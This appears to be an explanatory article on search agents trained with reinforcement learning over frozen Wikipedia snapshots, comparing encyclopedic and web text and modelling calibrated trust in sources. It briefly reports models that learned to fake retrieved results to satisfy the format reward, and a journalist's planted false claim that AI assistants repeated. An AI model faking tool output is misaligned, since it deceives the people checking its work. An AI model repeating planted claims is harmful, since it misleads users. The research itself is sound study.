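# Search agents trained on Wikipedia and how far they trust retrieved text

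## Search agents and the Wikipedia snapshots they train on

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Researchers build such agents because a model's parametric knowledge (what it can answer from its weights alone) is limited to its training data and contains mistakes. Since 2025, much of the open research on search agents has used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions with a search tool and an algorithm makes its behavior on successful attempts more likely.

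In many of these experiments, the search tool searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, usually from 2018, instead of the internet. The text in that copy is mostly accurate, consistent and neutral. An agent later used on the open web will read pages that may be commercial, partisan, outdated, copied from one another or machine-written. This difference raises the question of how much the training teaches agents to trust retrieved text, and whether Wikipedia's clean text is the reason. The answer depends a good deal on what input the model gets during training and exactly what earns it a reward.

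### From retrieval to search agents

The older technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches once, using the question itself as the query, and pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, but doesn't choose the search. This works when the question and the passage that answers it share a subject, but it works badly for "multi-hop" questions, where the answer to one part supplies the search terms for the next. For example, finding where the singer behind a certain perfume was born requires the singer's biography, but the question doesn't contain the singer's name.

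*SmartSearch* (2026) describes the usual loop that a search agent follows. The model writes a thought, then an action, which is normally a query. The search tool returns an observation containing the few best-matching document fragments. The model repeats these steps until it answers. Each new thought depends on everything earlier in the transcript, including the retrieved text.

The search tool in these experiments is usually a dense retriever. A small neural network turns each passage in the retrieval corpus (the fixed collection the tool searches) into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings are close together. The network also turns each query into a vector, and the tool returns the passages nearest to it. Nearness depends on subject matter, so a false passage about a singer's birthplace can be as near to the query as a true one. Any sorting of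 good sources from bad therefore has to come from whoever picked the corpus or from the agent.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Most of the agents below learn mainly from an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The strictest version is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer string equals the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Two algorithms for turning rewards into changes of the weights recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and credits the model for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The model attempts the same question several times, and attempt *i* receives the credit

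A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely, the others less. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the group teaches the model nothing. In the basic version every word that the model wrote in an attempt gets the same credit, so a correct answer strengthens a well-chosen query, a lucky guess and a careless reading alike.

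### One question through Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to search with a recipe that many others have since copied. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted baseline among methods that reward only the outcome. *Search-R1* started from small open models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

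Jin and colleagues merged two public datasets for their training questions. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. The retrieval corpus is wiki-18, a 2018 snapshot of English Wikipedia that Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues split into about 21 million 100-word passages for a 2020 study of dense retrieval.

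Each episode opens with a short instruction, then the question. The instruction tells the model to reason between one pair of tags whenever it gets new information, to write a query between another pair if it lacks some knowledge, and to give its final answer between a third pair, without explanation. It also tells the model that it may search as many times as it wants, though the program stops the episode after four actions. It doesn't mention where the results come from or whether they could be wrong. Jin and colleagues deliberately kept the instruction minimal, without encouraging reflection or a particular way of solving problems, because they wanted to observe what the model learned by itself.

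In one of their printed transcripts, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent answers the perfume question, which asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The agent writes down what it needs to find out, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". The closing search tag halts the model. A program extracts the query, and a retriever called E5 finds the three nearest passages. The program pastes them into the transcript between a fourth pair of tags, and the model resumes writing. The article on the perfume names Britney Spears. A second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", returns part of her biography, which gives McComb, Mississippi. The agent then searches for the location of McComb, reads a passage about the town, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". In training, that string would match the reference and earn a reward of 1. A model trained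 by reinforcement learning without a search tool attributed the perfume to Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification, but it verifies little. The passage on McComb confirms that the town is in Mississippi, which the biography had already stated, and as printed it has no bearing on whether Spears was born there. The agent took the birthplace from a single passage, which was reasonable because it was searching Wikipedia.

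The transcript of an episode mixes the model's own words with Wikipedia's, and the algorithm has to treat them differently. Jin and colleagues multiply each token's contribution to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if the retriever supplied it. Otherwise training would also adjust the model's tendency to produce passages it never wrote. The 7-billion-parameter agent reached an average exact match of 0.431 with this exclusion and 0.343 without it. The model still reads the passages before writing its next thought, though, and the reward strengthens or weakens what it did in response to them. An agent can therefore learn habits for dealing with encyclopedic text without being trained to produce it.

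The main result is the agent's average score of 0.431 across seven question-answering benchmarks. Plain RAG averaged 0.304 with the same corpus, retriever and number of passages, and the model averaged 0.181 without retrieval. The agent's relative gains over RAG were largest on multi-hop questions. It scored 0.196 against RAG's 0.058 on MuSiQue, a hard multi-hop set, and 0.638 against 0.585 on TriviaQA, where one search is usually enough.

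The comparison somewhat overstates the method's gain. The agent that scored 0.431 started from the base version of Qwen2.5, while the RAG score comes from the instruction-tuned version. The agent that started from the instruction-tuned version averaged 0.385. Reinforcement learning without a search tool also raised the average, to 0.276, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning to reason, or to phrase answers the way a string match requires. Learned search still provides a clear gain after both corrections.

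Jin and colleagues also varied the number of passages per search. The average score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suggest that one passage too often misses the answer, while five include more irrelevant material, which may teach the model to use retrieved text less because the extra context is often unhelpful or misleading. This is a hypothesis about a modest difference in scores, but if it is right, a model's reliance on retrieved text varies with the quality of what the tool returns during training and is not fixed by the method.

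### R1-Searcher and its two stages

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, used a similar design but a different method to get the model to search at all. Their corpus is the 2019 English Wikipedia from KILT, a collection of benchmarks for knowledge-heavy tasks. It has 29 million passages of 100 words, each with its article's title attached, and the retriever is a network called BGE. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, like Jin and colleagues, excluded retrieved text from the loss.

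The first stage uses only 350 questions, and its reward does not depend on the answer. The model gets 0.5 if it searches at least once, whatever it searches for, and another 0.5 if its output has the right format. Song and colleagues found this stage necessary for the Llama model, which otherwise answered without searching.

The second stage uses 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop set. It no longer rewards searching and instead rewards word overlap with the reference answer, measured by F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. For the perfume question, the answer "McComb" would score 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, whereas exact match would give it 0. A badly formatted output loses 2 points. The format rules forbid models from writing the search results themselves, because some had learned during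 training to fill the space between the document tags without sending a query.

Song and colleagues found that agents did much better when trained on word overlap rather than exact match. Averaged over three benchmarks, the agent's answer contained the reference answer 60.6% of the time after training on word overlap and 39.7% after training on exact match. Jin and colleagues had done reasonably well with exact match, so the difference may be partly due to the rest of the setup. In the R1-Searcher comparison, a wrong answer under exact match lost a point, whereas in Search-R1 it earned zero.

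On HotpotQA, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers, the Llama agent answered 74.6% of questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for plain RAG using the same starting model. On MuSiQue, which was not used for training, the figures were 28.2% and 9.8%. Song and colleagues also connected the Qwen agent to Google for one benchmark, and its accuracy rose. These results can't be compared directly with Search-R1's because the original papers score answers differently. *Beyond Ten Turns* (2025), which introduced a later agent called ASearcher, tested both 7-billion-parameter agents on the 2018 Wikipedia with the same tools. Search-R1 averaged 54.3 on word overlap and R1-Searcher averaged 52.2. With a language model as judge, the gap was smaller, at 55.4 and 54.7.

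Song and colleagues were most concerned about models relying on their own memory. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, and complained that the fine-tuned model leaned on internal knowledge that is often wrong. One example question asked when the last British king from the House of Hanover died. The fine-tuned model decided from memory that the king was George III and searched only for the date of his death. The agent trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king, found William IV, and gave the right date. On questions like this, relying more on retrieved text and less on memory is treated as progress, and it usually is an improvement when the text comes from a corpus like Wikipedia.

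### Why researchers freeze the corpus

Song and colleagues say they use a local copy of Wikipedia because of speed and cost. Reinforcement learning requires many searches. Search-R1 trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 512, and each episode could include several searches. Newer agents search far more. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports 73.2 million calls to its search and browsing tools over one full training run. Its local index answers a query in about 0.15 seconds, roughly ten times faster than an online search engine.

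*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two models trained as search agents that handle both images and text. Each was trained for a single pass over the data with identical settings, one on a local copy of Wikipedia and the other on live Google results. The local run was 13.1 times faster, had no search fees, and kept over 96% of the live run's accuracy. That is a strong practical argument for the frozen copy, but the comparison measures accuracy on benchmark questions, which may reveal nothing about how an agent treats a bad source.

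*SearchGym* (2026) puts the search fees for a web-trained version of ASearcher at over $500 per run. A well-funded laboratory can easily afford that, but the fees add up for a university group that wants to compare several algorithms, model sizes and reward rules, with a run for each.

Repeatability may be the most important reason to train on a frozen corpus. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains with real web services, lists what can go wrong with them: variable delays, failed requests, rate limits, pages that change, and interference from advertisements and from text written to rank well in search engines. These problems add variance to training. GRPO attributes differences in reward within a group of attempts to what the model did, so if the same query returns different pages on different attempts, the model is partly credited for luck. A frozen corpus removes that problem and lets another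 group rerun the experiment a year later.

*SearchArt* handles the instability of live search by storing the results of each query and reusing them when the same query recurs. It also filters out advertisements. Both steps are sensible, but they mean that an agent can train on the live web without ever seeing some of the material that makes the web hard to read.

### How far the setup has spread

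Several later agents also used the frozen Wikipedia, with small changes to the setup. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the December 2018 snapshot with an E5 retriever and five passages per search. Unlike Search-R1's instruction to the model, its instruction calls the tool a Wikipedia search tool and describes its purpose as finding factual information, a difference that matters for trust. *Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same snapshot with three passages per search for an agent called AutoRefine, which writes a short digest of the passages after each search. ASearcher also has a local variant, in sizes of 7 and 14 billion parameters, alongside the variants that train on the web.

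| Agent | Frozen corpus | Training questions | Reward (main stage) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia, 2018 | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Exact match |
| R1-Searcher | Wikipedia, 2019 | 8,148 from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA | Word overlap; −2 for bad format |
| ReSearch | Wikipedia, December 2018 | 19,938 from MuSiQue | Word overlap; 0.1 for good format if there is no overlap |
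| AutoRefine | Wikipedia, December 2018 | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Word overlap; 0.1 if only the digests contain the answer |
| ASearcher (local) | Wikipedia, 2018 | About 35,000, from public sets and machine-written | Word overlap multiplied by a format score |

All five give the largest reward for a correct final answer. AutoRefine adds a small reward when its digest contains the reference answer, so this too encourages extracting the right string from the passages.

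Wiki-18 spread partly because it is convenient. Chen, Li and colleagues took their corpus from FlashRAG, a toolkit that supplies the passages with their vectors already computed. Uni-Agent's *Train a Search Agent*, a tutorial for a training toolkit, has users set up a local Wikipedia service before they start. In 2026 Zhao and colleagues described wiki-18 as widely adopted, even though it lacks many of the articles that the training questions depend on. They add that the field has no agreed standard for the retrieval source or the tools, and that researchers fall back on multi-hop question sets with local retrieval.

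The most ambitious open work no longer relies on a frozen Wikipedia. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Bathys* that reinforcement learning for search agents began with local retrieval over static corpora and more recently moved to live web search. Some projects fall in between, using a frozen corpus that isn't restricted to an encyclopedia. *LiteResearcher* trains on a local store of about 32 million pages from more than a million web domains. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on ClueWeb22, a stored snapshot of the web, and uses live search only for testing. These projects help in studying trust because they separate two properties that wiki-18 combines, being fixed and being clean.

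### What is public about commercial research agents

Much less is public about the text that commercial research agents, such as OpenAI's deep research, train on. Deep research browses the web and compiles reports with citations. According to its system card, *Deep research*, the model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files from "new browsing datasets created specifically for research use cases". The launch announcement, *Introducing deep research*, mentions reinforcement learning on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python.

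Clicking and scrolling make little sense on 100-word passages, so the agent was presumably trained on web pages or something close to them. Neither description specifies which pages were used, whether they were live or stored, how many were unreliable, or whether the reward ever depended on noticing the unreliable ones. It is therefore only a conjecture that findings about Search-R1 and its relatives apply to an agent like this one.

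## In what ways encyclopedic text is clean, and in what ways it is not

Researchers often assume that search agents train on cleaner text than they encounter later. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Careful Queries, Credible Results* that local retrieval relies on "trusted, static data" and that the open web is "saturated with misinformation". But they also describe local sources as often outdated or incomplete, so a corpus that is clean in one respect can evidently be poor in another.

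Calling text "clean" can mean at least eight things: that it is accurate, consistent between passages, neutral in tone, free of commercial or hostile motives, mostly not copied, uniform in style, up to date or complete. Wikipedia doesn't do better than the web on all eight, and for several of them the available figures for Wikipedia and the web measure different things.

### Errors and contradictions

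Accuracy is the share of a corpus's claims that are true. The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy is an informal one that the journalist Jim Giles ran for *Nature* in 2005. He sent science articles from Wikipedia and the Encyclopaedia Britannica to experts and asked them to mark the errors. According to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), they found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that later studies repeated the comparison with larger samples, and that over time Wikipedia has typically done better than general encyclopedias.

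These studies don't give the share of claims that are false, and their experts didn't review ordinary web pages. Still, Britannica is a demanding standard, and a typical web page on the same subjects would probably not do as well against it.

Some of Wikipedia's errors last a long time. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined problematic citations of retracted papers and found that editors had deleted 54.9% of them, added a note about the retraction to another 12.2%, and left 32.9% (278 citations) uncorrected. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true. A frozen snapshot such as wiki-18 also keeps errors that editors have since fixed, so it is probably somewhat less accurate than the live encyclopedia.

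Consistency, or whether passages agree with one another, matters separately from accuracy because an agent that reads two conflicting passages has a warning that something is wrong, even if it can't tell which to believe. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 short factual statements at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. For each one, a program built on a language model searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradicting text. It flagged 44 statements, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, since the program can miss contradictions.

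The contradictions vary in size. In a larger collection that Semnani and colleagues compiled from well-maintained articles, 54.7% of the contradictions were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. The rest included logical contradictions and differing definitions. History articles had the highest rate of contradictions, and mathematics articles had a much lower one.

Wikipedia's contradictions also affect the datasets that researchers build from it. In AmbigQA, which derives from Natural Questions, 4.0% of the answers conflict with other text in the corresponding Wikipedia dump. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set, 7.3% of the claims that annotators marked as supported have the same problem. According to one FEVEROUS claim, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table of its dukes dates the title's creation 23 years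 earlier. An agent training on wiki-18 would never see that conflict, because Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) removed the tables when they made the corpus for *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*.

An agent in training probably comes across contradictions now and then. Semnani and colleagues attribute them to outdated information, editors' limited awareness of related articles, and human error. The agent is much less likely to come across a dispute in which each side has published its own version of events. It is harder to say how often web pages contradict each other, because there is no audit of the open web comparable to the one of Wikipedia.

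### Tone and motive

Wikipedia requires its articles to have a neutral tone, which means they can't take sides. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), articles must represent fairly and proportionately the significant views that reliable sources have published, and editors must keep their own opinions out. The web as a whole has no such rule, so an advocacy group or a newspaper columnist can argue for one side.

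Wikipedia's editors don't always follow its neutrality rule. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate articles about 1,394 members of government, each with one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The models rated 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles and 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased. These percentages are hard to interpret because the models disagreed so much. Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of articles as neutral, and Anthropic's Claude only 25%. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more reliable, since all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia.

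Politicians are harder to write about neutrally than most subjects, and an agent looking up a singer's birthplace will see little of this slant. Grokipedia is also just one website, and it resembles Wikipedia more than most websites do. It seems safe to assume that the average web page about a politician is less neutral than the average Wikipedia article, but this comparison doesn't show it.

Wikipedia and the live web differ much more clearly in motive. A publisher has a commercial or hostile motive if it gains when readers visit or believe a page, whether or not the page is true. Wikipedia carries no advertising. Anyone can edit it, so wiki-18 presumably preserves some self-promotion and vandalism from the day of the snapshot, but outsiders can no longer add to it, as they still can to the live web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson,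 Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a journalist put a fabricated claim on a personal page, and mainstream AI assistants repeated it as fact within a day.

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points to a related difference in control. Developers who use a local corpus can inspect the text and delete any that turns out to be bad, while developers of web agents depend on a search company's ranking, which changes constantly and which they can't correct.

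Commercial motives are the norm on the web. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites whose informative prose comes almost entirely from language models. In one sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 79.6% of these sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, such as advertising, affiliate links or a service for sale. Even among the other sites, 59.9% did. A plumber's website may explain a leaking pipe well, but its author has commercial reasons to write that an encyclopedia editor normally lacks.

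In 2025, He and Govindan also sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries taken from the titles of wikiHow articles. For 43.8% of the queries, the first ten results included at least one machine-written site, and Bing ranked such sites barely lower than others. Machine-written sites made up 13.6% of the sites that had enough prose to classify. The real share is probably higher, because the detector missed every test site that He and Govindan generated with some of the newest models.

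Dong and colleagues looked for content farms, which publish shallow articles stuffed with keywords to attract search traffic. They used GPT-4.1 to write a query for each of 1,000 fictional users, collected the top ten Google results, and used the same model to classify the sites. It flagged 380 of 8,933 as content farms, or 4.3%. This is a rough estimate from a single model. If it is about right, and content farms are spread evenly across the results, an agent that reads three results per search would encounter one in about one of every eight searches.

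Machine-written text is even more common if the count includes text that people wrote and a model edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl contained text that a model wrote or edited in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and around 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. AI assistants also cite pages like these in their answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

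These percentages show that a web agent regularly reads pages whose publishers wanted traffic or sales and put little human effort into the text. Wiki-18 contains very little of this material, partly because it predates the models that now produce it. The percentages don't measure how often the pages make false claims. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that AI-generated text isn't necessarily of low quality, and a careful company may well use a model to write accurate pages.

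### Copying and style

If nine pages copied a claim from a tenth, the ten pages are no better evidence for it than the tenth alone. A paraphrased copy, or echo, is particularly hard to recognise because its wording differs from the original. An agent rarely faces this problem in a corpus with little copying.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) is unusual in applying the same two methods to Wikipedia and to web text. One method finds nearly identical documents, and the other finds repeated runs of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

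| Corpus | Nearly identical documents | Text inside a repeated run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| C4, a filtered web crawl | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews, pages from news sites | 13.63% | 19.4% |

Some duplicates had already been removed from C4 and RealNews, so the gap between Wikipedia and the raw web is probably larger than this. Much of the repetition in RealNews comes from several websites running the same news article. In Wikipedia, the duplicates were mostly software-generated pages, such as sports results. Software-written articles date back to Wikipedia's first bot, which turned US census results into pages, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025).

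Lee and colleagues counted only copied wording, so their figures miss most repeated claims. The figures also date from before language models made rewording an article nearly effortless. In another study, He and Govindan found 18 websites that sent their advertising revenue to the same account. The sites had published more than 290,000 articles on subjects such as recipes and home life, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. An agent that counts websites could mistake this one owner for 18 independent sources.

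*Dated Data* (2024), a study of how old the knowledge in language models is, found many exact and near copies of Wikipedia pages, often from different dates, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An agent that checks a Wikipedia article against a second website may therefore be reading an older version of the same article.

Wikipedia passages and web pages differ just as sharply in style. Karpukhin and colleagues removed infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages along with the tables, and put the article's title in front of each 100-word passage. The passages in wiki-18 therefore look much alike whatever their subject, while web pages vary. Only 58% of the Common Crawl pages that Visokay and colleagues examined yielded at least 500 characters of main text. Among pages from the sites in He and Govindan's Bing results, 44.3% had enough English text and also passed a filter for ordinary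 prose. The uniform format is convenient for training, but the agent never sees an encyclopedia entry next to a sales page, where the difference in wording could help it decide which to believe.

### Experts' views of curated and web sources

Ahead of a 2026 referendum on whether Iceland should resume European Union membership talks, Einarsson and colleagues compared the two kinds of retrieval on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the EU. Google's Gemini models answered each of 287 questions twice, once drawing on a curated corpus of about 670 expert-written, editor-approved articles and once searching the web and choosing their own pages. Five social science students with a background in European affairs scored the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

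The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined (35%), and in 16 of the 262 curated answers (6%). Einarsson and colleagues warn that the reviewers judged the two groups by different criteria, so the gap doesn't show that the curated sources were about six times better. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but could flag a curated article only as outdated, on the grounds that editors had already vetted it. The study therefore assumed that the curated articles were trustworthy and can't be used as evidence that they were.

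Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The flags fell on only roughly 10% of the 1,088 sources that the web answers cited.

In their comments, the reviewers mostly objected to the type of source. Seventeen comments were about a partisan or otherwise non-objective outlet, 16 about an opinion piece, and 15 about a second-hand report where the original was available. Six were about Wikipedia, so by the strictest reviewers' standards, the text that search agents train on isn't fully trustworthy either. A flagged source didn't necessarily contain a false claim.

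The model had already been instructed to prefer reputable sources and given a list of suitable websites. In a separate test, that list raised the share of citations to the listed sites only from 12% to 21%. Reviewers found no significant difference between web answers with and without flagged sources in whether they addressed the question, stayed within its scope or avoided fabrication, but they judged fewer of the answers with flagged sources fit to publish.

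The curated corpus also had a serious weakness. Its articles date from 2011 to 2013, and curated answers were judged to address the question in only 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for web answers. When the corpus lacked the material, the answers usually acknowledged this. Among answers that did address the question, accuracy was similar, at 89% for curated answers and 85% for web answers. A search agent with an encyclopedia faces the same trade-off, but the gap in coverage would be narrower because Wikipedia is much larger than a few hundred Icelandic articles.

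### What wiki-18 lacks

Wiki-18 is a copy of the English Wikipedia from December 20, 2018, so it is nearly eight years old. The live web is more current, although it also contains old pages.

The snapshot's age probably does less harm in training than one might expect. Most of the training questions come from datasets published between 2018 and 2022, with answers drawn from Wikipedia, so the reference answers should usually agree with the snapshot. A more important limitation is that every passage has the same date. On the web, an agent can find pages from 2019 and 2026 that disagree because the world has changed, and it has to work out which is newer. A single snapshot offers almost no practice at this. Dai and colleagues add that web search engines let an agent filter results by website or date range, which the local search tools used in training do not.

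Completeness is whether the corpus contains the text needed to answer a question. Wikipedia falls short here because many of its articles treat their topics superficially, according to *The Most Important Laboratory*. Wiki-18 is even less complete because it leaves out tables and lists, which contain many facts that Wikipedia gives nowhere else. According to *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021), the method behind wiki-18 also discards blocks of fewer than 100 words, which would eliminate the shortest articles, and can cut a passage off abruptly.

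An early sign of the problem appeared in Karpukhin and colleagues' own work. They tried to match each Natural Questions item to the passage in their new corpus that contained its evidence, and dropped items that failed to match because of the processing or a different Wikipedia version. Of 79,168 training questions, 58,880 remained, so about a quarter had no match. Some of the dropped questions may still have been answerable from another passage.

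The multi-hop question sets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list the Wikipedia documents that support each answer. Zhao and colleagues looked for all of these documents in wiki-18 and found that 295,331 were missing. Of the 9,000 training questions they drew from the three sets, 3,321 (37%) had evidence that was missing from wiki-18. They added the missing documents to make a corrected corpus called Wiki-fixed. The share will differ for an agent such as Search-R1, which trains partly on Natural Questions, but it is unlikely to be negligible. The missing documents also affect what a model learns in training, because it can sometimes guess the answer from memory and still earn the reward.

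### Which differences hold up

Wikipedia text is cleaner than web text in motive, copying and style. It is probably more accurate too, though nobody has counted the false claims in Wikipedia passages and in an agent's web results by the same standard. Wikipedia has measurable faults in consistency and tone, and it is plausible but unmeasured that it still does better than the web on both. Wiki-18 is less current and less complete than either the web or today's Wikipedia.

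The wiki-18 corpus contains plenty of mistakes and omissions, but very few passages by someone who had a reason to mislead. The difference matters because reading a second passage will often expose a mistyped year, but it offers less protection against a false claim that someone has published on many pages at once.

The format of the passages gives an agent little basis for judging whether to trust them. In training, it sees only the article's title, which gives the subject, and up to 100 words of text. It isn't shown the author, the date or the publisher, though the publisher would be the same for every passage. A web agent can often see an address and a byline, but these can be misleading. The address CGS.org once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit organisation, and He and Govindan found that it later hosted generic machine-written blog posts on topics from weather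 to tattoos. An agent trained only on wiki-18 has had no practice in using or questioning such signs.

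## What it means to trust retrieved text to the right degree

An agent has calibrated trust in retrieved text if its confidence in a claim, after reading it, matches how often such claims are true. For example, about 80 of every 100 retrieved claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be true. An agent can be miscalibrated by trusting too little, such as by ignoring an accurate encyclopedia, or too much, such as by believing every sales page.

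Calibration depends on two habits. Default trust is how readily an agent accepts a retrieved claim when nothing marks the source as good or bad, as is usual with wiki-18 passages. Source discrimination is how much the agent's acceptance changes with the reliability of the source. Research on how people use autopilots and other machines makes a similar distinction. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, uses "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities, and "resolution" for how precisely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a person trusts very good and very bad machines almost equally.

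Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much to trust other people's word by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. Fricker, who opposes this view, formulates it in *Against Gullibility* as a right to assume "without evidence" that the speaker is trustworthy. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, since otherwise a reader could justifiably believe a random blogger. But reductionists who appeal to the reliability of testimony in general also face a problem, because people talk about everything from quantum mechanics to their taste in music and are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. The text an agent retrieves from outside Wikipedia is just as mixed.

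### A worked example

Suppose a question has eleven possible answers. From memory, an agent gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and each of the ten alternatives 0.03. It then retrieves a passage that gives one of the alternatives, B. Let r be the source's reliability, meaning the probability that it gives the true answer. Otherwise, it gives one of the ten wrong answers at random. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, used this model to decide between conflicting databases, though they assumed every answer was equally likely at the start.

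If B is true, the passage gives B with probability r. If any other answer is true, it gives B with probability (1 − r)/10. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | passage) = 0.03r / (0.03r + 0.97(1 − r)/10).

With r = 0.95, B has a probability of about 0.85. With r = 0.60, B's probability is only 0.32, and A is still the better answer at 0.49. B becomes more likely than A when r passes 0.70. An agent that always repeats the passage's answer will therefore do well with the first source but be wrong about two times in three with the second.

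Trusting a passage completely means setting r to 1. The agent then becomes certain of B, however confident it was in A. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) finds that, in a similar case, an observer who models a source this way keeps the stated belief whatever evidence comes later.

An agent can trust its sources correctly on average and still fail to tell good ones from bad. With the same numbers, suppose half the passages come from sources with a reliability of 0.95, half come from sources with 0.60, and the agent treats them all as having the average reliability of 0.775. Whenever a passage gives B, the agent assigns B a probability of 0.52. That matches how often B is correct across all such passages, but the probability should be 0.85 when the source is good and 0.32 when it is poor. An agent that answers B every time is right in 52% of these cases. One that could tell the sources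 apart would answer B for the good ones and A for the poor ones, and would be right in 63%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which is about people taking advice from AI systems, distinguishes between the loss caused by relying on advice too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell signals apart. In the example, an agent that always kept to A would be right in 35% of cases, 28 percentage points below the best possible. Raising its default trust would recover 17 of those points, but only source discrimination could recover the other 11.

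An agent rarely knows r in advance, but the claim itself is some evidence about it. If the agent starts out thinking r is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.60, a passage that gives the unlikely answer B should lower the probability of 0.95 from 0.50 to 0.37, and a passage that gives A should raise it to 0.61. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people also revise their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim is. One of the unexpected claims it tested was a nurse's advice to treat a severe cough with Valium. An agent that updates this way will, if its memory is mistaken, trust the sources that could correct it less.

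### Copies and shared mistakes

With r = 0.60, a second, fully independent passage that gives B would raise the probability of B from 0.32 to about 0.87. If the second passage only copies the first, the probability should stay at 0.32, and an agent that counts both as independent evidence will be confident in an answer that is probably false.

*Data Fusion* gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third, so a majority vote gets three of the researchers wrong. The paper proposes detecting copying by looking for shared errors. Independent sources often agree on the true answer because there is only one, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake when many are possible. This method needs many facts from each source, though, and a search agent that has read three passages about one question has almost nothing to compare.

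Pages can also share an error without copying, for example because of a common misconception or because several people want readers to believe the same falsehood. If every mistaken page gives B, the chance of seeing B when it is false is 1 − r, ten times what it was before.

| Passages giving B | Probability of B at r = 0.95 | Probability of B at r = 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, errors spread evenly | 0.85 | 0.32 |
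| Two independent, errors spread evenly | 0.999 | 0.87 |
| One, all errors fall on B | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Two independent, all errors fall on B | 0.92 | 0.07 |

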